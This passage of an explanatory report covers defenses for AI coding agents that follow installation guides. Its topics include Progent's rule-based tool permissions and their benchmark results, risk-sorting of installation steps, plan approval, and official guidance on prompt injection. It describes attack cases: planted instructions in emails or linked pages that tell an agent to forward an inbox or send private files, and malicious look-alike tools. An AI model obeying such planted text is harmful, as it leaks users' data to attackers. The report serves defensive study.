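Their principle, taken literally, would prevent an agent from following an installation guide. In their ten case studies, the software engineering agent fits only one pattern, the dual LLM, while an assistant that organizes files fits four. A practical compromise is to limit the harm an action can do. A bad installation in a disposable container does little harm as long as the user discards the container and nothing harmful leaves it.

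### Progent's rules for each task

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that depend on the user's request. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

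1. The first rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model restricts the posting rule to that name, which takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt.

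The attack could also deceive the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical conditions, makes this comparison. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but never grow.

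Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without a defense | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every request for more permissions, so the results don't depend on anyone's judgment. When a person reviewed the first rules and every later addition, no attacks succeeded. Progent also reduced successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, which was already more resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

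Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The share would probably be higher for an installation guide, because the instruction "Follow this guide" might at first justify only permission to read the guide.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for covering only tool calls, so an attack can still make the agent give the user false information. It adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules, and that hostile tool results could cause an update that loosens those rules. Progent's approval step prevents this only if the approver refuses the update.

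Allowing a setup script by name also does not limit what the script does, a weakness the rules share with approval prompts. Most failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled genuine ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. A user choosing between two similar package names has the same problem.

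### Sorting the steps of an installation

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Their examples of actions for human review include system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

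For an installation, the runtime could classify each action by whether the user can undo it, how far its effects reach and how sensitive the data is:

| | Allow | Ask a person | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The user can easily restore the earlier state | Recovery is possible but costly | The damage is permanent and the task doesn't require it |
| Reach | Effects stay in the sandbox | The action brings in code from a new source or changes the wider computer | The action weakens security or affects other people's systems |
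| Data | The action exposes no private data | Project data goes to a service the user knows | Passwords or private files leave the computer |

If an action meets the criteria for more than one level of restriction, the strictest should apply. Sending a password file, for example, changes nothing on the user's computer, but nobody can undo the disclosure. Refusing such actions outright is better than asking the user to approve them, because an installation almost never needs them and the user might approve an attacker's request. A user with an unusual reason can still perform such an action themselves.

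The next table applies this to six steps of the installation example. The second column assumes a runtime that asks for approval before most actions other than reads, like Claude Code's Manual mode.

| Step | Asking before most actions | With limits and sorting | Reason for the new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's guide | No prompt | Allow | Reading changes nothing |
| Open the linked page | Prompt | Allow | The address comes unchanged from the guide, so the agent can't add private data to it |
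| Install sample-db, which the project declares | Prompt | Allow | The version is fixed and the package stays in the sandbox |
| Edit the project's database settings | Prompt | Allow | Version control can undo the edit |
| Run a setup script from the linked page | Prompt | Prompt | The code comes from a source the user did not choose |
| Run the project's tests | Prompt | Allow | The sandbox has no credentials or network access at this step |
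| **Total prompts** | **5** | **1** | |

If the linked page also contained a planted instruction to send a private file elsewhere, the first runtime would show a sixth prompt, while the second would block the action without showing one.

The remaining prompt can include the script's contents and source, and the user has more time to read them. But in Yan's study, reducing the number of prompts did not by itself improve people's decisions. Each automatic permission also gives an attacker something to exploit, as the trusted tools did in Weng's prototype. For example, if sample-db is malicious, its code runs without a prompt, and only the sandbox limits the damage. The runtime must also distinguish ordinary settings from files that start programs or instruct agents, such as AGENTS.md.

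### Approving actions, plans or departures from a plan

Approving each action lets the user check exact details, such as a package's version, but it takes the most prompts and makes it hard to judge how the steps fit together. Approving a whole plan takes one prompt and shows the steps together. People also seem to consider plans more critically than individual actions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But the user has to decide before some details exist, and the approval protects them only if the runtime prevents the agent from doing anything outside the plan.

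As with CaMeL, an enforced plan prevents planted text from adding a step, but not from changing the contents of a planned one. An installation plan should therefore set the packages, versions and sites in advance, as well as the order of the steps.

Asking the user only about departures from the plan directs their attention to unexpected actions. Progent works roughly this way, requiring approval only when the agent seeks a permission it does not have. If an error message recommends another package halfway through the installation, the user sees a prompt only for that package. But a planted step that is already in the plan never triggers a prompt.

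Combining these approaches makes sense for an installation guide. The agent could first read the guide and its linked pages without permission to change anything, then propose a plan that gives the source of each step. The runtime would highlight risky steps, such as the setup script, for separate approval. After that, it would request approval only for actions that depart from the plan. The user would still have to recognize a malicious step in the plan, but would see it next to its source and before anything had run.

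### Predicting a user's answer

The runtime could also reduce prompts by learning what each user usually allows. Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with various tools. They could allow or refuse each request once or permanently.

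The researchers then built a predictor that combined a user's past decisions with those of similar users. They tested it on 7,563 permanent decisions by 181 people:

| Version of the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No past decisions from the user | 66.9% |
| Decisions from one to four earlier tasks | 77.7% |
| All available past decisions | 85.1% |
| Only the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident | 94.4% |

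Participants allowed 5,244 of these requests, so a program that always predicted "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The predictor was slightly less accurate than that until it had some of the user's own history. With the full history, it would still have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user wanted to refuse.

The confident version makes fewer mistakes but saves less work. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong and leave the rest to the user. The test also left out one-time decisions, which were more than half of people's answers. In those cases, people wanted the assistant to ask again, so their preferences may be harder to predict.

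The predictor was less accurate when a person's preferences varied. It was right only 49.0% of the time for one participant, who shared data freely for travel and health but usually refused for finance and shopping, compared with 98.0% for a participant with very consistent preferences. Accuracy also fell when people disagreed with each other. It was 100% for fitness goals but 59.1% for payment details, where the predictor usually withheld data that users would have shared.

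A predictor can correctly anticipate a user's choice even when that choice is unsafe. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a predictor trained on such answers would learn to repeat the mistake. The study covered data sharing, not shell commands. Wu, Yang and colleagues present their predictor as an early exploration and suggest leaving uncertain cases to the user. The predictor seems best suited to preferences about ordinary data and poorly suited to approving a script from an unfamiliar site.

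### Official guidance

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. It argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats data as a command, by keeping data and commands separate, but language models have no such separation. David C recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, along with logs that would reveal an attacker's failed attempts. An organization that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

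He also endorses the rule that an agent reading someone's text should have only the privileges that person would have. Few users would let the unknown author of a linked page install software on their computer, so a strict version of this rule would stop the installation. The same permission would be much easier to justify in an empty container.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its detailed guidance. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects for its security controls, but the outline on the project's page in October 2026 covers predictive AI. The project's new name follows a September executive order telling US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's related publications include Booth's (2026) post on managing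 agents' identities, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and Hamin's (2026) draft classification of attacks and defenses, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

The most restrictive guidance, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Many programmers already use agents for much more, but the advice is practical for installing unfamiliar software, because a developer can usually provide a separate environment with no sensitive data and inspect the result before using it elsewhere.
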